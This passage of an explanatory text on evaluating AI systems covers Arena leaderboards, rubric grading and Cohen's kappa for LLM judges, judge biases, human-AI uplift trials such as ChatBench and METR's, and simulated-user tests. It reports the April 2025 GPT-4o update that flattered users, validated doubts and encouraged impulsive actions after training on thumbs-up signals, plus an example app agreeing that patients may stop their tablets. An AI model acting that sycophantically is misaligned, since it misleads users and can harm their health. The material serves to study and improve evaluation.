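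The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena wasn't the one it released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. When this data made up 70% of the training mix, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with real voters. The result still suggests that developers can improve a model's performance on arena-style prompts without making it much better in general.

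Arena has only partly changed its rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it marks the scores of pre-tested models as preliminary until the models have enough new votes. It still lets companies test several unreleased versions and see the results privately, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score.

### How a rubric becomes a score

An LLM judge can vote between two answers, or it can apply a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Take the question about lisinopril, the blood-pressure drug, and whether a potassium supplement is safe. A pharmacist might write these criteria:

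| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns that the drug and the supplement can both raise potassium | +5 |
| Asks about kidney function or states an assumption about it | +4 |
| Names the blood test that would settle the question | +3 |
| Tells the user to stop taking the drug without seeing a doctor | −6 |

The evaluator's program sends the judge the conversation, the reply and one criterion to check the reply against. The program then adds up the points and divides by the highest possible total, here 12. A reply that gives the warning and names the test scores 8/12, or 67%. If it also tells the user to stop taking the drug, it scores 2/12, or 17%.

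The points reflect a judgement about what matters, and they can decide the ranking. Another reply that asks about the kidneys and names the test, but omits the warning, scores 7/12, or 58%. If the pharmacist had given the kidney criterion 8 points instead of 4, this reply would have scored 69% and the first 50%. An evaluator should therefore publish the points and check whether reasonable changes to them alter the ranking.

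### Checking the judge with Cohen's kappa

Before relying on a judge, the evaluator needs people to grade a sample of the same replies. Suppose a doctor and an LLM judge each decide whether 100 replies meet the kidney criterion:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor: met | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Doctor: not met | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

They agree on 86 replies, which sounds good. But a judge that answered "met" every time would agree with the doctor on 85. Cohen's kappa measures how much better the agreement is than chance:

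κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two decided independently at their own usual rates, they would both say "met" on 0.85 × 0.89 = 75.7% of replies and both say "not met" on 0.15 × 0.11 = 1.7%. Chance agreement is therefore 77.3%, and κ = (0.86 − 0.773) / (1 − 0.773) = 0.38, which is weak agreement. The judge caught only six of the 15 replies that failed to mention the kidneys, and the evaluator most wants to find replies with that failure.

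The same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72 if each had accepted half the replies, so an evaluator should report the table as well as kappa. For comparison, the human coders who audited benchmarks for Vishwarupe and colleagues agreed on 92% of scores in the main group, with a kappa of 0.85.

A judge can agree with people on most replies and still score consistently higher or lower than they do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore also reports the offset, the gap between the judge's average score and people's. In the table, the judge accepts 89% of replies and the doctor 85%, so the offset is four percentage points. The same paper points out that uncertain human labels can make a machine look as good as a person. If two doctors agree with each other only 70% of the time, a judge needs to match them only 70% of the time to look as good as a doctor.

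Running the judge repeatedly does not replace this check. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's. It also cites the usual evidence for judges, that they agree with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. That figure may not hold in specialist subjects, where agreement varies with the task and the human raters' expertise.

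Agreement on single answers also doesn't guarantee the same ranking of models. *Mediocrity is the key* compared judge-based rankings with the one from Chatbot Arena. Across a dozen choices of reference model, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.43 and 0.54, so the judge and the voters put roughly 71% to 77% of model pairs in the same order. Some of the disagreement may come from different prompts, and voters aren't always right either.

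### Which biases judges still have

The best-known fault of LLM judges was position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever answer came first (or second). The standard remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, as *Reliability without Validity* (2026) does in its audit of judges. If the verdict changes with the order, the evaluator records a tie. This remedy now matters less, because *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias had almost disappeared from judges released in 2026.

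Length bias persists. The same study found that all five of the 2026 LLM judges it tested favoured wordier answers, and that emotional tone and appeals to authority also affected their judgments. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct these biases, since the longer answer is still longer when it comes second.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, is harder to measure because the judge's answers may be better. The evaluator therefore needs an independent measure of quality. If a judge prefers its own answers in 60% of comparisons, and people comparing the same answers prefer the judge's in 55%, only the five-point difference suggests bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges also favour models from the same family and models that work in a similar way. The result is therefore open to question when a company uses its own model as the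 judge.

One option is to average the scores of judges from several companies, and some evidence suggests that panels of smaller judges reduce bias. A panel still needs a sample of human grades, though, because strong judges that agree may have made the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research on more than 350 models in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even across companies.

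### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it flattered and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour known as sycophancy. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

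In its short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

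Before release, the model did well on fixed test sets, including those for behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not explicitly checking for sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

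OpenAI's accounts don't include how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't judge from them how reliable experts' instincts are or whether companies should trust those instincts over their data. The A/B test was more clearly flawed, because it measured approval, which a model can gain by being sycophantic.

Suppose users of the medicines app say they will stop taking their tablets because they feel fine. One version of the app agrees with them, gets 90% thumbs-up, and 30% of the users stop. Another explains why the tablets still matter, gets 70% thumbs-up, and 10% stop. A team that chose between them with an A/B test on thumbs-up would pick the more harmful version, and a larger test would make the team more confident in that choice. To reverse the decision, the team would have to measure what users did or whether the replies were right.

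OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to try some updates on volunteers first. These were intentions, written days after the event. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a better measure than instant clicks but has a similar weakness, because someone can still be pleased a month later with advice that harmed them.

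### Style control, expert rubrics and representative raters

Style-controlled rankings add style terms to the Bradley-Terry model and rank systems only by β, the strength coefficient. If a system leads by 50 points and its answers typically have one standard deviation more bold text, the adjustment attributes roughly 18 of those points to the bold text and leaves a lead of 32. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

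When Zilinskas and colleagues compared the original and adjusted rankings with seven capability benchmarks, controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with every benchmark. None of the differences was statistically clear, so the data don't show that the adjusted ranking tracks capability better or worse, even if it looks like a correction to anyone who already expected GPT-5.3 to win. Arena acknowledges a similar limit for its newer control for positive tone, since positive answers may also be better.

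Agreement with capability tests is the wrong standard for interaction quality. If bold text helps a patient find the dose in a long reply, removing its effect removes something of value. An evaluator could settle this for a particular product by giving people the same text with and without bold and measuring how quickly and accurately they find the dose. Until then, it is sensible to follow Zilinskas and colleagues and publish both rankings side by side.

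Evaluators can also design votes so that style matters less. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-play, used short answers, gave its raters detailed criteria and made them justify each choice. The longer answer won only 51% of comparisons. The study introduced these measures together, so it can't show which helped, but criteria and reasons are easy to add to any comparison.

Ordinary users often can't tell whether an answer is right, so some evaluations use rubrics written by experts. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test in which doctors wrote the criteria for replies to health questions. Such a rubric would catch the sycophantic reply about the tablets if it included a criterion about the danger of stopping them. It can miss anything its writers didn't think of, and an LLM usually applies it, so the judge's biases remain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* notes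 that HealthBench's criteria were refined for its grader, which is a good reason to repeat the comparison with doctors whenever the grader changes. Like any score based on the text alone, a rubric score can't show whether the patient understood the reply.

The remedy for unrepresentative voters is to sample raters by demographic group. Suppose 60% of younger people prefer system A, but only 40% of people over 65 do. If 5% of voters are over 65, A wins 59% of the votes. If half of the intended users are over 65, only 50% of those users prefer A. An evaluator who knows the voters' ages can reweight their votes, but recruiting more older people is better, because with only 50 of 1,000 voters over 65, the margin of error for that group is about 14 percentage points.

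Choosing the groups means deciding whose preferences count. Ziems and colleagues observe that people who label data bring their own standpoint, while managers and clients often decide which values take priority. A representative sample would also have done little to prevent the GPT-4o episode if people in most groups like being agreed with.

### Signals from behaviour

Arena has begun to supplement votes with records of what users do. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again to rank systems on longer tasks. Another signal, steerability, tracks how a system responds to corrections, which is close to what an evaluation of interaction quality should measure.

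The original formula measured how often a system fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. If system X made ten mistakes in 100 replies and fixed nine when told, while system Y made two and fixed one, X would score 90% and Y 50%, even though X's users had to make five times as many corrections. In September 2026 Arena changed the formula to count every reply it can judge, so a system now gets credit for being right the first time.

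This is the sort of fault that checks on construct validity should catch before anyone publishes a ranking.

### When to use ratings

Ratings are the right measure when the objective is a person's experience. Nobody can judge better than the person concerned whether a companion app is pleasant to talk to, a bedtime story was fun, or a patient felt patronised. People from the intended group should use the system for its real purpose, and the evaluator should then ask them about the specific experience. Simulated users can't replace real users, because language models in that role tend to give inflated ratings.

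Low ratings are also useful when user experience isn't the objective. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can read those conversations to find out what. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence because it can come from a user who got good advice or from one who got the answer they hoped for.

It therefore makes sense to ask users of the medicines app whether a reply was clear and whether checking it took too much effort, but there is little point in asking whether it was correct, since most of them turned to the app because they didn't know the answer.

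## Running trials of people working with AI systems

Ratings show what people thought of a conversation. To find out whether it left them better off, an evaluator has to give people a task with a measurable result and compare how well they do with and without the system. Researchers call the improvement due to the system its uplift.

### Choosing the comparison

A full trial has three conditions. In the AI-alone condition, a program sends the tasks to the model. In the user-alone condition, people do the tasks without the model, and in the user-with-AI condition they can consult it. Suppose that people make the right decision about their medicines 45% of the time alone and 55% of the time with the medicines app, and that the model behind the app gets 80% right when given the same questions directly. The uplift is ten points, but people with the app still do 25 points worse than the model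 alone, which means that many of the correct answers the model can give aren't reaching them.

The conditions to compare in a trial depend on the decision it will inform. A health service considering whether to offer the app needs to compare people with and without it. If the service has already decided to buy an app and is choosing between two, it can compare people using one with people using the other. A company that wants to stop having a pharmacist review the app's answers should compare the model alone with the model plus pharmacist review.

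A control group working "without the system" can have no help at all or whatever people normally use. If its participants can't look anything up, they will do worse, which makes the system's uplift look larger. The health service's patients already have search engines, so the service should let the control group use them.

The evaluator can put each person in one condition or have everyone work in both. In the second design, people act as their own controls, so differences in ability mostly cancel out and the trial needs fewer participants. But participants may carry what they learn in one condition into the other, and they can't come fresh to a question they have already answered.

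### Randomising, preregistering and paying

Software should assign people to conditions at random. If participants chose their own condition, the app's users might be younger or better educated than the control group, and the evaluator couldn't separate those differences from the effect of the app. It should also assign questions at random, so that neither group gets an easier set.

Some people won't follow instructions, but researchers usually still analyse everyone in the group to which the software assigned them. If one in ten people in the control group secretly used the app, that group's accuracy would rise from 45% to 46%, and the measured uplift would fall from ten points to nine. That reduction is small compared with the bias that could result from removing the rule-breakers, who may differ from everyone else.

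Dropouts can cause the same bias, so evaluators should report how many people left each group. In the medical trial of 1,298 people described at the start, Bean and colleagues lost 101 participants after assignment. Each of the four groups lost 20 to 30, which is no more uneven than chance would produce.

Preregistration means publishing the plan, including the main comparison and the rules for excluding data, before collecting results. It matters because most trials allow many comparisons. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) reports 80 significance tests. Even if there were no real differences, about four would come out significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Chang and colleagues preregistered their main analyses, so readers can tell which tests they planned. Researchers can still change a plan if they say so. After technical failures, Bean and colleagues dropped their target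 of exactly 300 people per group, collected 600 answers per group instead, and reported the change.

Paying for correct answers gives participants a reason to try. In ChatBench, Chang and colleagues paid $5.00 for about 25 minutes' work plus $0.10 per correct answer. In their pilots, the bonus raised accuracy by only about three percentage points. Bean and colleagues paid everyone the same amount whatever they answered. The small effect of the bonus in ChatBench makes it less likely that flat pay explains their participants' poor results, although a ten-cent bonus is a weaker incentive than actually having the symptoms.

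A bonus also tempts people to cheat by looking up answers elsewhere. Chang and colleagues checked for this in the pilot by looking at 66 cases in which someone replaced a wrong answer with a right one after using the chatbot. In 63 of them, the new answer matched the chatbot's, so few people seem to have cheated this way.

### How many people a trial needs

The required number depends on the smallest difference that the evaluator wants to detect. For two percentages p₁ and p₂, written as fractions, the standard formula for the number of answers per group is

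n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial has an 80% chance of producing a significant result if the true difference is p₁ − p₂. To detect a difference between 45% and 55%, the evaluator needs 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 answers per group. Halving the difference to five points roughly quadruples the number, to nearly 1,600.

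The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Nine answers from one person are not, because someone who is good at the task will tend to get several right. If each person gives m answers and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

This multiplier is the design effect. With nine answers per person and an assumed correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.8. Each group then needs about 700 answers, from 78 people.

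The correlation is a guess until a pilot provides an estimate, and the required sample size is sensitive to it. At a correlation of 0.3, the trial would need 147 people per group. Asking each person more questions reduces the sample size only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.1, the trial would still need 51 people per group with 30 answers per person, and at least 39 however many questions each person answered.

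The analysis has to allow for the correlation too. An evaluator who treated the 700 answers as independent would report margins of error about a quarter too small. The simplest fix is to calculate each person's percentage of correct answers and compare the group averages, using 78 scores per group instead of 700. Adding more people can't make up for having too few questions. A trial with thousands of participants and three questions about blood-pressure drugs would measure performance precisely on those three questions only.

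### ChatBench: exam questions as conversations

Chang and colleagues compared a standard benchmark with conversations about the same questions. They used 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, after removing faulty ones. Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Half the participants went straight to the chatbot for those nine questions, and the rest had to try each one alone first.

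The published dataset has 7,336 conversations, including two pilots. The main results come only from the preregistered study of 650 people.

For the AI-alone condition, the researchers ran each model 50 times on every question. When models had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, the average absolute difference between their accuracy and user-with-AI accuracy was 21 percentage points. It fell to ten points when the researchers used a more realistic prompt, which contained only the question and options, and let the model reply freely.

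About half of the 21-point gap came from the answer format rather than from people's involvement. GPT-4o scored 49% on high-school maths when it had to answer with only a letter and 85% when it could write freely. The ten-point figure is therefore the fairer estimate of how much the score changes when a person asks the questions.

The table uses the free-form replies and the participants who went straight to the chatbot. The two models have separate user-alone columns because different people used each model.

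| Questions | Users alone | GPT-4o alone | Users with GPT-4o | Users alone | Llama alone | Users with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High-school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

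GPT-4o led Llama by about 25 points on average when the models worked alone. When people used them, the lead shrank to nine points, or five if people had tried the question first. A buyer who relied on the benchmark would have greatly overestimated the benefit of paying for the larger model. But the benchmark ranked the two models correctly, since users did better with GPT-4o in all five subjects. Models this far apart are easy to rank, so the results don't show whether a benchmark could correctly rank two models only three points apart.

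AI-alone scores were also a poor guide to which questions people would get right, with a correlation of only 0.45 across questions. Chang and colleagues simulated users who matched the model's own accuracy on every question, keeping the same small number of answers per question, and got a correlation of about 0.9, so chance variation from the small samples can't explain the weak correlation.

Their standard errors are calculated as if each answer came from a different person, but this probably doesn't affect the main findings. If the correlation between one person's answers is around 0.1, as in the earlier example, the significant differences in the table between free-form AI-alone scores and user-with-AI scores would still be significant.

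### Where the conversations lost the answer

Some participants tried each question before using the chatbot, so their answers show directly what it changed. It helped them correct 54% of their wrong answers and led them to abandon 10% of their right ones. At those rates, someone who would get 55 out of 100 questions right alone would gain about 24, lose about five, and finish with 74.

The researchers then looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 runs. People using it still got some of these wrong, in more than 300 conversations. One might suspect that they had ignored good advice, but GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. (Another copy of GPT-4o did the classifying, so these figures are approximate.)

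In 69% of the conversations, the user's first real message did not closely rephrase the question, and it often left out information. For example, one maths question asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 could not be a number that rounds to 500. A user who asks only "what rounds to 500?" can get a correct reply, 450 to 549, but still has to work out which option falls outside that range.

The design of the trial probably contributed to this. Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, partly to prevent trivial conversations, so participants had to retype the question and had a reason to shorten it. The researchers argue that people with a question of their own have nothing to paste. This argument is convincing for someone asking about a headache, but less so for a student with a worksheet or an employee with a contract, who would paste in the text. For those users, the free-form AI-alone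 score may be the better estimate.

### The medical trial: two places where information was lost

The medical trial comes closer to a situation in which people have no text to paste into the model. Participants read about a patient's symptoms and irrelevant details of their life and medical history, then had to decide what to tell the model. Participants later named the conditions they had considered, and Bean and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

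They also searched the conversations for those conditions, so it is possible to see roughly where the right answer disappeared:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

On average, the model's replies in conversation scored about 26 points lower than the model did alone, and participants' answers scored at least 34 points lower than those replies. Better questions from the model could reduce the first drop but wouldn't necessarily help people use its replies.

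The researchers read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to say. The models also made mistakes. One focused too much on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. Some participants, though, noticed that the model had misunderstood them and steered it back to the right conclusion.

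Participants had trouble recognising the right condition even when a model mentioned it. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then named, 38.7% were correct, so picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been nearly as accurate.

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among participants who used a model. If a third of the participants with a model named one, about 47% of the control group would have. Yet participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes.

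People with and without a model did about equally well at choosing a course of action, but this result is less clear. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on the difference between groups is nearly six percentage points, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not one of a few points.

The scoring may also have exaggerated the gap on conditions. An answer earned full credit if any condition it listed was correct, which favours long lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that answers directly may well list more. The scoring rule can't explain why people with a model did worse than the control group, because it applied to both.

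The study used only ten scenarios, all about common conditions, so the percentages could be quite different for other illnesses. The finding that a capable model doesn't automatically help its user has more support. Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which AI alone did better than doctors using it. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and in the other, a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only slightly.

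ChatBench, like the medical trial, used models from 2024, and newer ones might avoid some of these failures.

### CORE-Bench: agents halve the time

Trials with newer systems have also tested experts who hand whole tasks to an agent. After finding that their corrected benchmark was saturated, Nadgir and colleagues ran a small trial on the same kind of work, reproducing the results of scientific papers. Five people worked on 20 papers in machine learning and social science, in 50 sessions of up to three hours. They used GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI in half the sessions, and in the rest they could search the web but not use generative AI.

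Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The standard error, which allows for repeated sessions by the same person, implies a range of roughly 1.6 to 2.7. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the time limit and none of the sessions with it did.

An effect of this size is hard to dismiss even with five participants, but all five were among the paper's authors. They knew which condition they were in and could have unintentionally worked harder with the agent. No participant was assigned a paper they had helped select, which kept prior knowledge from distorting the times but couldn't remove expectations about the agent.

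The trial also measured time but not correctness. It had no verified answer to check against, so a session that quickly produced a wrong reproduction would have counted in the agent's favour. Participants who do the work by hand also learn how the code and data fit together, a benefit that Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge their measure leaves out.

The agent did everything after the initial setup in 19 of its 25 sessions, so the trial mostly tested delegation. Without an AI-alone condition, it could not show whether having a person involved improved anything. Elapsed time may also understate how much time the agent saves users, since a user might spend only ten minutes on a task that takes the agent an hour.

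### METR: the disappearing control group

METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon chart, has measured how AI tools affect programmers' work. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks from their open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had believed it was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

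This result was good evidence that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed those developers down. The follow-up makes it a poor guide to later tools, though people often cite it as evidence about AI programming tools in general.

METR (2026) began that follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

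Some developers refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which would often be the tasks where AI helped most. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, for an average saving of 30%. If the developer submits all of the 60 but only half of the 40, the trial will measure a saving of 22.5%. If they submit only the 60, it will measure 10%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the developer chooses which tasks to submit before they are assigned.

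METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. A bias in this direction is plausible, but the data can't show how large it is. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took, since they worked on something else while they waited.

Assigning everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but it would be less realistic than METR's trial, in which people worked on their own projects. METR is also considering whether to have each developer use AI for all their tasks or none. That would prevent selection between tasks but make recruitment harder, because even fewer people would agree to work entirely without AI. Shorter trials with higher pay look more promising to me, since people who wouldn't tolerate a month without their usual tools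 may tolerate a day.

Repeating the medical trial today would raise a version of this problem. Its control group mostly used search engines, before AI summaries were common in search results. A control group told to use its normal methods would now see AI answers too, so the trial would compare one AI product with another. That may still be the right comparison for a health service, but it would no longer measure the effect of having AI compared with not having it.

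### The case for centaur evaluations

Some researchers want trials like these to become a standard way to compare AI systems. They call a test of a person and an AI system working together a centaur evaluation, after the mythical half-human, half-horse creature. *UpBench* (2025) credits the proposal to a 2025 position paper by Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* sets out what such an evaluation must specify: who the human is, what the person and the model can see and do, and how the evaluator scores the result. It summarises each system i with a function borrowed from economics:

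Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Y is the team's performance, K is the computing budget and L is human time in minutes. The AI-alone score is fᵢ(K, 0), and the user-alone score is fᵢ(0, L).

Suppose system A scores 80 alone and 82 when a person spends ten minutes working with it, while system B scores 70 alone and 88 with the same ten minutes. An AI-alone benchmark would rank A higher. B is better for anyone willing to spend the ten minutes, because each minute adds 1.8 points instead of 0.2. The function doesn't determine L, so the evaluator has to find out how much time real users spend.

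*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so tests of AI working alone encourage systems that replace people and neglect skills such as asking a useful question. The paper cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which the most accurate AI was not always the best teammate, because people found it hard to predict when it would be wrong.

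The argument about neglected skills is convincing, because few benchmarks score clarification or help with checking. The claim that benchmarks push the economy towards replacing workers is harder to assess. Companies can save money by automating jobs whatever researchers measure, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how much of the pressure to replace workers comes from benchmarks.

Uplift requires only that people do better with the system than without it, but advocates often hope for a team that beats both the person and the AI. In ChatBench, people who went straight to the chatbot outscored both people alone and the model alone in three of the ten combinations of subject and model, but their lead over the better of the two was not statistically significant in any of the three. Other tasks may suit teams better. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Woelfle and colleagues in which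 people and AI together assessed systematic reviews with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone.

### The case for testing AI alone

Testing an AI system alone is cheaper and faster than running a trial with people. For ChatBench, a program collected more than 118,000 AI-alone answers, while the trial with people required hundreds of participants, ethical approval and two pilots.

Cost is a weaker objection for simple tasks than for expert work. At ChatBench's rates, paying participants in a trial with three groups of 78 people, one for each of two systems and a control group, would cost about $1,200 to $1,500. A company that spends millions on a model can afford this before a release. The trial would have to use questions that crowdworkers can reasonably answer, and recruiting patients would cost more. Testing professionals is far more expensive and, as METR found, they can be hard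 to recruit.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that nobody can run a trial of every new version. They propose using AI-alone benchmarks to screen systems, substitutes for people (such as simulated users) to refine them, and real participants when a system is close to release. This is sensible as long as the screening doesn't reject the systems that would have worked best with people. In the example above, a company that kept only the system with the higher AI-alone score would have discarded B.

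A more serious objection is that people are becoming less involved. If an agent can finish most tasks by itself, its AI-alone score is a good estimate of what the user will get, and the time people spend on the tasks matters less. The 19 sessions in which GPT-5.4 did all the work support this view. Kulveit and colleagues themselves agree that a self-driving car needs thorough testing without a human driver to correct it.

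But this trend doesn't extend to every use. Kulveit and colleagues cite Anthropic's usage data, in which the share of tasks that an automatic classifier labelled as augmenting a person rose from 47% in 2025 to 52%. The data cover only one company's users and depend on the classifier, but they give no sign that people are ceasing to work with AI. Someone who asks about a headache still has to describe the symptoms and act on the reply, however capable the model is.

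Even with a highly autonomous agent, a person usually specifies the task at the start and decides at the end whether to accept the result. In the CORE-Bench trial, one session needed substantial clarification before the agent could begin, and in another the agent made a major error that the user had to correct. These two sessions are too few to estimate how often users catch such errors. An evaluator could measure this by adapting the error-detection test for the medicines app and planting mistakes in an agent's finished work.

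## Using simulated users to test multi-turn conversation

Trials with people are slow, so many evaluators have a language model play the user instead. They give this model, called a user simulator, a goal and have it chat with the system under test. A simulator can repeat the same conversation hundreds of times for a few dollars, but the results apply to real users only if the simulator behaves enough like them.

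### Why single-turn tests miss underspecified requests

An underspecified request, such as "Can I take ibuprofen with my tablets?", leaves out information the system needs to fulfil it as the person intends. Here, the right reply depends on which tablets the person takes. A good system would ask, or give a provisional answer and revise it when the person mentions lisinopril. A single-turn test ends after the first reply, so it can't measure whether the system uses the new detail.

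In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) object that most multi-turn tests are "episodic", meaning that each turn sets a subtask that the evaluator can score separately. For example, a user might ask for an email and then for a French translation of it. Both requests are complete when they arrive, so the test doesn't check whether the model can piece together one request from several messages.

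### Splitting one instruction into pieces

Laban and colleagues turn ordinary benchmark questions into underspecified conversations by "sharding" them. One example is a maths problem about Jay, who is making snowballs. Its five pieces are:

- the question of how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight
- the fact that he is fighting his sister
- his speed, 20 snowballs an hour
- his target, 60 snowballs
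- the complication that 2 melt every 15 minutes

Eight of every 20 snowballs melt, so the right answer is five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will output three hours and must then replace that answer.

GPT-4o proposed how to split each instruction into pieces and the researchers checked the splits, which produced 600 sharded instructions across six tasks. In each conversation, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees all the pieces, reveals at most one per turn, and rewords it to fit the conversation. A classifier labels each reply from the model being tested, for example as a clarifying question or an attempt at an answer, and the original benchmark's rule scores the attempts. The conversation ends when the tested model gets the answer right or the pieces run out.

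The researchers inspected several hundred conversations and found errors by the simulator or the scoring software in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%. When they gave models all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording did little harm.

Such checks matter because sharding can introduce errors. For *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), eight people reviewed 504 generated conversations and found that the labels often treated a detail as necessary when it only confirmed what anyone would assume. A model could therefore be marked as answering too early when it had enough information. The researchers corrected the labels and dropped 81 conversations.

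Across 15 models, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instruction arrived in pieces. This is a relative drop, so models kept about 61% of their score. The table shows two of the strongest models:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, full instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in pieces | GPT-4.1, full instruction | GPT-4.1, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 68.1 | 96.6 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 43.8 | 93.0 | 46.0 |
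| Calls to other software | 97.8 | 36.3 | 94.7 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 90.2 | 64.3 | 91.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 46.2 | 54.6 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 31.2 | 24.9 | 26.5 | 13.3 |

Gemini scores three points higher than GPT-4.1 on calls to other software in the single-turn test, but GPT-4.1 leads by 27 points when the request arrives gradually. A buyer who expects users to explain their requests bit by bit would choose the wrong model by relying on the single-turn score.

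In a smaller experiment, splitting an instruction into just two pieces made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini perform worse. However, neither model did worse at translation when the simulator revealed a German document two sentences at a time, presumably because each sentence can be translated without waiting for the rest.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to find out whether models had lost the ability to do the task or become erratic. For each instruction, they defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If a model's captions for one table score 80 at the 90th percentile and 30 at the 10th, its aptitude is 80 and its unreliability is 50.

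When models received instructions in pieces, their aptitude fell by 16% on average and their unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly become less reliable rather than less able.

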